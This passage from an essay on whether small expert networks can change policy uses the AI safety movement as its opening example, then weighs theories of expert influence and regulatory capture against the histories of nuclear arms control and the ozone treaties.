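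Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes a stronger case for trying to build a constituency. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He expects Congress to legislate on AI anyway, and he expects the organized groups that take part to shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants to appeal to worries people already have, such as their children's safety or a data center near their home. The article cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

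That poll supports both sides. Few people will march about extinction alone, so a large movement probably needs to take up other issues too. But members who joined because of jobs or data centers might not defend a budget for testing dangerous models. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that public enthusiasm often fades after a reform passes, just as the groups that lost money prepare to fight again. A mass movement may therefore be more useful for passing a law than for protecting it later.

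Patashnik's cases suggest that a law's design also affects whether it lasts. If a law required AI developers to hire independent auditors, within a few years there would be audit firms with trained staff, long contracts and a strong interest in keeping the requirement. These firms would still be there after the protests ended, although they would also have a reason to be lenient with the developers who paid them.

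## The view that power and industry decide and experts follow

People who trust expert networks and people who think reform needs a constituency mostly agree that experts can change policy, but they disagree about whether the change lasts. A third group of scholars doubts that experts change much at all. They think governments act on expert advice when it suits people who already have power, so the famous successes may only show that some experts agreed with them.

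Scholars from two fields hold this view. Realists, who explain international politics by the relative power of states, think strong governments decide which advice counts. Political economists who study regulation think organized business decides. The two groups can disagree, since a powerful state sometimes wants a rule that its own companies oppose. But both would expect even united, well-placed experts to lose if the strongest interests are against them.

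### Strong states and their choice of experts

Stephen Krasner made the realist case in a 1991 study of international rules for telecommunications and satellites, which Sebenius (1992) summarizes in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*. Governments were mostly arguing over which of several workable arrangements to adopt, and Krasner concluded that the more powerful ones got the arrangement they preferred. Technical experts could have identified the workable arrangements, but that would not have settled which one to adopt.

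Sebenius accepts that the governments wanted different things, but he thinks Krasner has not shown that power explains the results. He also cites the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that "bargaining power" often means only that the winners won. Realists therefore need to say who was powerful, and why, before they look at who got their way.

Haas thinks governments did rein in the experts on climate change. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a history of how climate change became a political issue, reports that a 1985 conference of scientists at Villach, Austria, confirmed that the world was warming and moved toward calling for political action. The US Department of Energy, which opposed such action, objected that government officials had not taken part. The United States then proposed an assessment led by governments, which became the Intergovernmental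 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Member governments elect its chair. Haas thinks governments were trying to regain control of an issue that scientists had pushed up the agenda too quickly, and that they have kept the science "on a tight leash".

This is good evidence that governments can limit experts, but not that experts never mattered, because governments would have had no reason to rein in scientists who had no influence.

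Governments can also choose between rival experts. Dunlop studied disputes over growth hormones for livestock and rbST, a biotechnology product that raises milk yields. Experts in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and their conclusions served to justify opposite policies.

### Why a small industry can beat the public

The best-known argument about business is the Chicago economist George Stigler's claim, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public is now called capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

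Stigler's main example was the American limit on oil imports. He put its cost to the public at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American at the time. Someone who lost $25 had no reason to spend weeks studying oil policy and writing to Congress. The refiners who received import quotas each had a lot of money at stake, and there were few enough of them to organize. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups can act together more easily.

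Elections don't correct the imbalance, because people vote for a representative who will decide hundreds of questions. Stigler imagined a politician who opposed oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. Most voters would agree on each point, but few would care enough to base their vote on it. The industries that lost their favors would pay for an opponent's campaign.

He also explained that companies often prefer regulation to cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, whereas a license keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

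On this view, experts sometimes succeed because their advice also suits industry. If the cap on groundwater pumping also banned new wells, farms that already have wells might come to support it because it would keep out nearby competitors. The hydrologists would see their advice become law and could easily overestimate their own influence.

Stigler thought it was pointless to lecture regulators about the public interest or to replace them with better people. In his view, reformers who wanted a commission to act differently had to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for helping the industry. If he was right, a hydrologist who takes over a licensing office will gradually start to act like her predecessor.

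### How far the evidence supports Stigler

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads carried freight over longer distances, on which trucks competed less well.

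Carrigan and Coglianese give another possible explanation. States with long rail routes may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Stigler also examined when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, but admitted that those results were "not robust".

Later events fit the theory less well. Within a few years of the article, Congress passed environmental and consumer laws that industry opposed, and by the early 1980s the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas. Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wrote in ProMarket that his experience made Stigler's claim very hard to believe. Sunstein has seen far more regulations than Stigler did, but a reviewer in Washington may not notice how a rule changes over ten years of enforcement.

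Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman proposed a more moderate version in 1976. He argued that politicians want support from consumers as well as companies, so they seldom give an industry everything it asks for. Peltzman later argued that different political forces often drive the creation of a regulator and the way it operates, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes. For example, an angry public might force Congress to create an agency after a disaster and then lose interest, leaving the agency to deal mainly with the companies it regulates. Peltzman's version fits the evidence much better than Stigler's.

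### Obscurity helps companies too

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied when business gets its way. He examined the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the second company's managers. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules. Political parties mostly left the subject alone, and organized managers shaped the rules to their liking.

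Stigler emphasized votes and money, but Culpepper thinks campaign donations matter less than lobbying capacity and the deference that politicians and reporters show to managers' expertise. A legislator who has never thought about takeovers needs someone to explain them, and managers readily do so. Culpepper summarizes his view as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Companies can also use the obscurity that Bazelon and Yglesias recommend to advocates in their "Secret Congress" argument, usually with more staff and better data. Suppose the water ministry sets up a committee on the pumping cap, with two hydrologists and five engineers from the largest farms. When the minister asks what a 20 percent cut in pumping would cost, only the engineers have the records to answer, and no reporter is there to ask whether their figure is too high.

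Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, writes that leaving an issue to expert committees favors business because companies appoint many of the experts and managers serve as experts. The same concern applies to international capital rules for banks, which large banks helped to write. It therefore helps to check who employed the experts when they are said to have decided a policy quietly.

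Experts can still influence policy quietly. Culpepper notes that the bias toward business can be challenged when companies disagree among themselves, and experts should also do well on matters that companies don't care about. Some of the obscure laws that Bazelon and Yglesias admire are probably of this kind. Money for clean energy research, for example, gives companies much less reason to fight than a limit on their emissions would. Quiet victories on such bills are weak evidence of what would happen to a bill that cost a large industry money.

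Business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Swiss voters approved proposals on executive pay and immigration that business opposed, but business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized companies. In Ireland, American technology companies kept favorable tax treatment through years of political turmoil. Governments knew that growth depended on those companies' investment, which gave the companies what political scientists call structural power.

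Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, add that people can raise or lower an issue's salience. Experts who are losing in committee could therefore take their case to the press, although they might then lose the quiet access that Bazelon and Yglesias value.

### What expert agreement leaves open

Political scientist Karen Litfin's 1994 study of the ozone negotiations, summarized in *Knowledge, Power and Order*, found that many scientists were reluctant to say what governments should do about their findings. Intermediaries, whom she calls knowledge brokers, did much of this instead. Anyone can use a result once scientists have published it.

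Litfin argues that interpretations of a fact matter more than the fact itself, and that the dominant interpretation limits which policies officials even consider. If hydrologists report that seawater is moving inland by 40 meters a year, for example, environmentalists can cite the figure to support a cap on pumping, and a construction company can cite it to support a desalination plant. A farmer whose well is 1,200 meters away can cite it to argue for waiting, since the seawater would take thirty years to reach him.

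Her argument shifts some credit away from scientists, but not to industry. If the description of a problem can rule out options, then ideas have their own influence, even over powerful people. Some of her brokers might also count as members of an epistemic community, since Haas never required members to be scientists.

Politics can affect experts' work as well as how it is used. Steven Bernstein found that the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions came to include more economists and to focus more on cost-effective policies. He attributes this to a wish to be useful to governments and thinks new science contributed little.

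Sebenius, a former US negotiator, objected in the 1992 volume on epistemic communities that Haas and his colleagues had almost no theory of bargaining. He described such a community as a coalition of "believers" who need to bargain to win over enough other people to get their policy adopted.

Suppose every hydrologist agrees that two countries sharing an aquifer can safely pump 100 million cubic meters a year. The northern country would rather have no deal than accept less than 40 million, and the southern country would refuse less than 35 million. The north's share could then be anything from 40 million to 65 million, a range Sebenius calls the zone of possible agreement. The hydrologists have helped both governments see that a deal is worth making, but hydrology cannot determine whether the north should get 42 million or 64 million. If the north builds a desalination plant, it needs a deal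 less and may refuse anything below 55 million. The range then shrinks to between 55 million and 65 million, although the aquifer has not changed.

Sebenius reports that when many experienced negotiators did the same kind of exercise, their deals varied widely across the possible range. The instructions fixed the facts and each side's interests, so much of the variation must have come from how people bargained. This is awkward for both realists and Haas, because it suggests that a negotiator's skill or luck can matter when neither knowledge nor power determines the result.

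### How governments and companies learn what they want

Haas's point that experts can change what a state sees as its interests is a good answer to scholars who explain everything by interests. A government cannot demand a share of the aquifer's safe yield until somebody tells it that the aquifer has one. Sebenius partly concedes this, saying that his own method, like game theory, does not explain where preferences come from.

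Companies, too, have to learn what their interests are, as American executives did after the regulatory laws of the early 1970s. But this answer works better for new problems than for old ones. Oil refiners in 1959, for example, could see without an epistemic community's help that an import quota was worth money to them.

It also leaves open who explains the problem to officials. If officials learn what a problem means from the industry that causes it, they may adopt the industry's interests as their own. Haas's contributors disagreed about how leaders use advice. Haas writes that those who drew on organization theory expected leaders to defer to credible experts in a crisis. Others expected leaders to accept only advice that served their existing goals and helped them win allies.

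Timing may reconcile some of this. Experts probably have the most influence early, before companies and governments have worked out what a policy will cost them. Once those costs are clear, experts have to defend the policy against opponents who know what they stand to lose.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations about the same cases.

| Question | If a small expert network is enough | If reforms need a constituency | If power and industry decide |
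|---|---|---|---|
| Was the public absent? | Yes, and the experts didn't need it | Perhaps at first, which left the policy exposed later | Often, which helped organized companies more than experts |
| Did experts or interests drive the result? | Experts, by changing what officials thought they wanted | Experts may win the vote, but beneficiaries keep the policy alive | Strong states or companies, which used the advice they liked |
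| Do gains survive a change of government? | Usually, through staff and routine | Only if organized groups would lose from repeal | As long as the same interests remain powerful |
| Do gains survive industry opposition? | Yes, while officials still trust the experts | If the defenders are organized well enough to fight back | Rarely |

A historian can check whether the public was absent by looking at polls, news coverage, letters to legislators and changes in what people bought. Culpepper's argument depends on public attention, so a policy that made the evening news every week is not a case of quiet politics, even if nobody protested.

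The order of events is the best evidence of whether experts or interests drove a policy. If a company or government wanted the policy before the experts had made their case, the experts probably gave it a justification. If it changed its position after their findings and had nothing else to gain, the experts probably persuaded it. Companies often have mixed motives, as shown by the dispute over why DuPont stopped defending ozone-depleting chemicals.

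A change of government is a test only if the new leaders wanted to end the policy. When they did, it matters who stopped them. If civil servants quietly kept the program running, that would support Haas and Adler, while lobbying by beneficiaries to save it would support Patashnik. If a powerful industry saved it, it would also matter, for Stigler's theory, how the industry benefited.

Industry opposition is probably the hardest test for experts. If companies fought a rule for years and still obey it, that is strong evidence against Stigler's view, but if they stopped fighting after rewriting its details, that is evidence for his view, even though the law is still in force. Inspection budgets, exemptions and the names of the people who drafted the latest version can help distinguish the two cases.

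## Nuclear arms control: did the experts act without the public?

Nuclear arms control looks like the best case for the view that a small expert network is enough to change policy, but the public was also active. The theory behind the main treaties of the early 1970s came from professors and defense analysts, and few voters could have explained it. *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler's article for Haas's volume, follows that theory from American research institutions to a treaty with the Soviet Union. In the same years, large crowds protested against nuclear tests and missile sites.

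### From the seminar to the White House

Most disarmament plans of the 1950s aimed to get rid of weapons. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists instead assumed that both sides would keep nuclear weapons for a long time, and asked which weapons made war more likely. Some worked at RAND, a research corporation funded by the US Air Force, and others at Harvard and MIT. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND had warned that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more broadly that if each side fears losing its weapons to a first strike, each has a reason to shoot early in a crisis, so two enemies can share an interest in keeping both arsenals safe from surprise attack.

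The group was small and well connected. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists Schelling, Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy, Abram Chayes and Jerome Wiesner among the participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Wiesner also sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. In 1961 President Kennedy made Bundy his national security adviser, Wiesner his science adviser and Chayes the State Department's chief lawyer. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year, which gave the government a permanent staff to work on the new ideas. Kissinger joined the White House under Richard Nixon in 1969.

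Adler argues that the experts mattered so much because nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders took their expectations of one from the experts' models. He also describes the group as several factions that agreed mainly on whom they opposed, which only loosely meets Haas's requirement of shared causal beliefs. The agreement did not last, and by 1969 Wohlstetter was testifying in favor of an American missile defense while Wiesner campaigned against it.

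### Why a defense can invite an attack

Missile defense became the theory's main test. Defending one's own cities sounds harmless, but the arms controllers thought it could make war more likely.

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack by either country would destroy 900 of the other's. If A attacks first, B can still fire back 100 warheads, enough to destroy A's largest cities. So A doesn't attack, and B holds back for the same reason. Now suppose A builds a defense that can shoot down 100 warheads.

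| What happens | Warheads that land on A without a defense | Warheads that land on A with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| B fires its whole force | 1,000 | 900 |
| B fires back after A's surprise attack | 100 | 0 |

The defense is almost worthless to A if B fires everything, because 900 warheads would ruin the country as thoroughly as 1,000. But if A strikes first, it escapes untouched. In a crisis, A's generals could argue that attacking is the only way to survive. B's generals would expect this and want to fire first, so war becomes more likely even though neither country wants one.

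B will also want more missiles. It needs 200 to survive an attack in order to land 100 warheads on A, so it builds 100 more. If A builds 100 more to keep up, A can destroy 990 of B's 1,100 missiles, and only 10 of the remaining 110 would get through. B has to build again. If A keeps matching B, the race ends only when each has 2,000 missiles, because a surprise attack would then leave B with 200. If A gives up the defense, both countries can stop at 1,000 and be no less safe than before.

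The argument has weak points. It assumes that a leader would trust an untried defense enough to bet the country on it, and that an attacker can find the other side's missiles. If B had put half its missiles on submarines that A couldn't locate, 550 would survive, and stopping 100 of them would not save A. Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the field's first books, came to think it perverse for a government to leave its own people undefended on purpose. He popularized the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", as an insult.

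### Persuading Moscow

A ban on missile defenses would work only if Soviet leaders accepted the same reasoning. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defenses would not stop a determined enemy and would set off an arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government.

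Persuading the Soviet side to limit missile defenses took years. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that even the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not accept the logic of deterrence at first. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defense was moral. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow. Formal talks began in November 1969, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defenses and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each.

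Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, searched the Moscow archives for evidence that the scientists had made a difference. He found a September 1972 report by Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. According to Evangelista, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov had a reason to exaggerate, because he was asking the authorities to keep supporting the group. He was more believable when he explained that the meetings let people who understood the problems pass what they learned to government bodies unofficially.

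In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista concludes from these archives and from interviews that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet decisions by strengthening the case for moderate policies over hard-line ones. Kraft and her co-editors (2018) are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly.

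Other explanations also fit the timing. Evangelista lists several, including the cost of the arms race, which Nikita Khrushchev had complained about in 1960 ("Missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them"). By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union also had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, so an agreement would no longer leave it permanently behind. And Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American engineers would build the better defense.

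Nazarkin, a former Soviet negotiator, points out in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that the two governments had swapped positions by the 1980s. The United States wanted to read the ABM Treaty loosely so that it could test defenses in space, and the Soviet Union insisted on a strict reading. This swap, too, is consistent with two explanations. Moscow may have learned the American theory while Washington partly forgot it, or each government may have opposed missile defense whenever the other looked more likely to succeed at it.

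The two governments also influenced which experts took part in the discussions. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the arms control agency's advisory board to pursue their own contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Evangelista and colleagues report that Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point. The theory that became the basis for a treaty let both superpowers keep their weapons. Scholars who emphasize power would predict roughly this outcome, although power alone does not explain why the superpowers chose to ban missile defense.

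Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability cannot explain the treaties on its own. He thinks the superpowers also wanted to keep their dominance and to calm publics and allies who were tired of paying for the Cold War. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) similarly argues that some supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted disarmament, others wanted stability, and others wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. The experts' theory therefore did not need to convince all of them.

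### Fallout and the test ban

The public was much more visible in the dispute over nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. New groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy bought newspaper advertisements and held rallies, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women stopped work for a day to protest. Pugwash began during this agitation, and its co-founder Bertrand Russell helped lead the British campaign for nuclear disarmament.

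The Soviet Union and the United States paused their nuclear tests in 1958 but resumed them in 1961. Negotiators could not agree on a full ban, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

The treaty suited the frightened parents better than it suited the arms controllers. It ended most of the fallout, but the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Public interest faded soon afterward.

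Fear of fallout doesn't fully explain the treaty. Cameron stresses West Germany, which both superpowers wanted to keep from building a bomb. A country that promised not to test in the atmosphere would find it much harder to develop one. McNamara also told the Senate that the ban could increase the American lead over the Soviet Union, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the majority probably included some senators who worried about fallout in children's teeth and others who cared mostly about staying ahead of the Soviet Union.

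### Missiles in the suburbs

Arms controllers persuaded Defense Secretary McNamara of the case against missile defense, but they did not prevent the decision to build one. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara explained why a large system would only lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles, then announced that the United States would build a small one, called Sentinel, against China. President Johnson was facing demands for a defense from the military and Congress, with an election a year away.

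Ordinary residents had more success. The Army chose interceptor sites near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and people did not want the interceptors' nuclear warheads near their homes. About a thousand people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, in January 1969. Around Chicago, physicists from a nearby government laboratory joined the local opponents. Most residents objected to the location, not to the theory of deterrence, but their complaints gave senators a reason to listen to scientists who had been criticizing missile defense for years.

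In March 1969 Nixon moved the system away from the cities, renamed it Safeguard and made its purpose the protection of American missile silos. Whether or not he intended it, this brought the program closer to the experts' theory. In the example above, a defense around B's silos would leave B with more missiles to fire back, which makes A less likely to attack. Many scientists still opposed Safeguard because they doubted it would work and feared it would grow.

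That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop the program, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor. The result helped the negotiations because Nixon still had a defense to trade away and could see that Congress was unlikely to pay for a much larger one. Three years later the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Without the protests, the United States might well have entered the talks while building a popular missile defense around its cities, which would have been much harder to give up.

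### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, who started the largest of these campaigns, was an expert herself. While working at a peace research institute in Stockholm, she learned that negotiators had failed to compromise between seven inspections and three, and wondered why they had not settled on five. In 1980 she founded a defense research institute in Massachusetts and wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She wanted people outside the arms control profession to be able to understand this proposal and demand it.

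President Reagan took office the next year, and his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), this talk turned the freeze into a mass movement. About a million people gathered in New York on June 12, 1982. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot. History News Network reports that support for the freeze passed 70 percent and that about five million Europeans demonstrated against new American missiles in the autumn of 1983.

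The nuclear freeze never became policy. Reagan did change his approach to the Soviet Union, but European governments, which faced protests at home, were pressing him too. According to History News Network, his national security adviser complained in early 1981 of "blackmail" by allies who wanted talks on medium-range missiles, while the State Department argued for agreeing to them.

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based missile shield that would have violated the ABM Treaty if built. He presented it as a way to escape the fear of nuclear attack. If the protests helped put that fear on his mind, they may have encouraged the kind of weapon that arms control experts had opposed for twenty years.

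### What Knopf found about protest

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf tested whether such protests had moved American policy. He first wrote case studies of the nuclear freeze movement and the campaign against nuclear testing. For a 1998 book, he added a study of the opposition to missile defense in the late 1960s and a statistical test. The statistical article, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control.

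Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concluded that protest mattered most in setting the agenda. Sometimes it pushed a government to act on nuclear war in general. Reagan had planned to finish a large weapons program before negotiating, but under pressure from the freeze movement he agreed to talk earlier and hurried his officials to prepare proposals. At other times protest moved a particular proposal to the top of the agenda. Eisenhower was open to arms control before the fallout scare, but he preferred his own "Atoms for Peace" plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. After the protests, his administration concluded that it had to give priority to ending nuclear tests.

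Knopf found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. They could matter again at the end, when a president needed help getting a treaty through the Senate.

The Eisenhower case is the most persuasive because it compares the same president before and after the protests, the kind of comparison Haas recommended. The statistical result is harder to interpret because a dangerous period in world politics may both bring out protesters and push presidents toward talks, and there were only a handful of presidents to study. Knopf acknowledges that he worked in the freeze movement as a student, which might have inclined him to overstate the influence of protest, but he concluded that protest had little effect on the terms of treaties.

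His distinction between agenda and content fits the ABM Treaty well. The public did not ask for a limit of 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and the case for any limit came from specialists. But they had been making that case since at least 1964, and in 1967 the United States decided to deploy a missile defense anyway. The changes that followed included growing Soviet strength, a new president and objections to the Senate from suburban residents. The treaty's timing depended on these changes as well as on the experts' arguments.

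The 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles is a less clear case of experts acting without the public. Its central idea, no such missiles on either side, had been popular among West German protesters and Social Democrats before Reagan proposed it in November 1981. Some of his officials liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Protesters probably did affect the treaty's content, helped by officials who supported the proposal but did not want a treaty.

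### Scientists under Gorbachev

The Soviet Union is a better test of what experts can do without the public, since its government did not tolerate mass protest for most of the Cold War. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) complains that, for this reason, disarmament activism puts much more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. Evangelista writes that Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

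The physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later. Soviet scientists had studied the proposed American missile shield and recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. The next year Velikhov and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in these projects, report that this openness had a dramatic effect in the US House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 for a reciprocal halt to all but the smallest tests. The Senate did not agree until 1992.

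Even in Moscow, scientists had to consider American voters. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, advised his Soviet hosts to stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to the planned American missile defense system. He argued that the system would lose political support in the United States if both countries were already disarming. Gorbachev kept the condition at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and the talks failed. He dropped it for medium-range missiles in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed a treaty on those missiles in December.

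Other people were giving Gorbachev the same advice by then, so Stone doesn't deserve all the credit. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons. His predecessors had heard from many of the same scientists but were much slower to act. Experts in a closed system may be able to change policy without public support, but only if the leader is willing to listen.

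## Protecting the ozone layer: scientists, consumers and chemical companies

Haas's case study in the 1992 volume was about the ozone layer. Ozone scientists had an advantage over the arms controllers because they could check their theory by measuring the atmosphere. They also faced companies that sold about a billion dollars' worth of ozone-depleting chemicals each year, which makes the case a good test of whether experts can win against industry.

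### From a chemistry paper to a treaty

General Motors researchers developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them to blow foam, clean circuit boards and, above all, propel the contents of spray cans. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there.

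In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and researchers had linked its loss to skin cancer in 1971.

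The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The European Community refused to follow, and in 1985 governments could agree only on the Vienna Convention, which provided for cooperation on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957, a loss the press called the "ozone hole."

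Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the European Community had proposed a freeze. The delegates settled on a 50 percent cut.

| Year | Agreement | What rich countries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperation on research |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Half as much CFC by 1998, and a freeze from 1992 on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers |
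| 1990 | London amendment | No more CFC production after 2000, and a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen amendment | An end to CFC production by 1996, and limits on HCFCs, the first substitutes |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | An 85 percent cut by 2036 in HFCs, the next substitutes |

### Haas's case for the scientists

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with affecting the timing and strictness of the CFC rules. Its members gathered the findings, took them to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both draw up their policies. Haas thinks they mattered most through their influence on the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because other governments and firms then had to respond to what those two did.

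The jobs these people held support Haas's argument. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members he identified, including Molina, Rowland, Farman, the NASA scientist Robert Watson and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. Haas also counted officials in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UN Environment Programme, which organized the negotiations. Watson led the scientific reviews that governments relied on, and Benedick was the chief American negotiator.

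Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaties, gives most of the credit for the 50 percent cut to American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months (cited in Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). This supports Haas if the officials held out because they believed the scientists, but it also fits Sebenius's point that skilled bargaining can decide how much each side gives up.

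The main difficulty for Haas is that scientists did not agree about the ozone hole when governments signed the protocol. Their models had predicted a gradual loss of ozone, and some researchers thought the hole had natural causes. Aircraft measurements tied it firmly to chlorine only after the signing. Karen Litfin argues that the officials and other intermediaries who pressed for controls succeeded by presenting uncertain evidence as a reason for caution, and that the hole made their argument persuasive. Her account includes some of the same people as Haas's but explains their success differently. An alarming discovery that they could not yet explain helped them more than an agreed theory had in the previous decade.

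### Shoppers and state legislators

The public was involved from the start, at least in the United States. Newspapers and television covered Molina and Rowland's theory heavily, and Sunstein reports that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. This happened before the federal ban. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a press conference that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other big companies did the same.

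State legislators acted before Congress did. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that a dozen states considered bills to regulate CFCs. Oregon banned them in aerosols, and New York required warning labels. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power over threats to the ozone layer. After the 1978 ban, American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent.

Most of these shoppers never joined an organization or marched, so they were not a mass movement in the sense used here. Environmental groups campaigned, but many people just switched from spray to roll-on deodorant. Sunstein thinks they changed their habits so readily because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up.

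Public interest faded once the aerosols were gone. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. In 1982 American delegates told other governments that the United States would not have banned aerosols if it had known in 1977 what it had since learned. Scientists kept publishing throughout this period, but governments agreed on no limits until after the ozone hole had put the issue back in the news.

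European governments had read the same papers. Sunstein reports that most of their citizens paid little attention to ozone, and that companies with money at stake heavily influenced policy. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports and listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), its main producer. Haas recommends roughly this kind of comparison between countries, but it cannot show whether public concern or the experts made the difference, because the United States had both the more anxious public and most of the scientists and officials on Haas's list.

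### Why DuPont changed course

DuPont fought the theory for a decade. One of its executives told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative", and the company warned that the industries that depended on CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against further rules.

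In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In almost every scenario, continued growth in CFC production caused significant ozone loss. That September DuPont changed its position and came out in favor of an international limit on production, though not a reduction.

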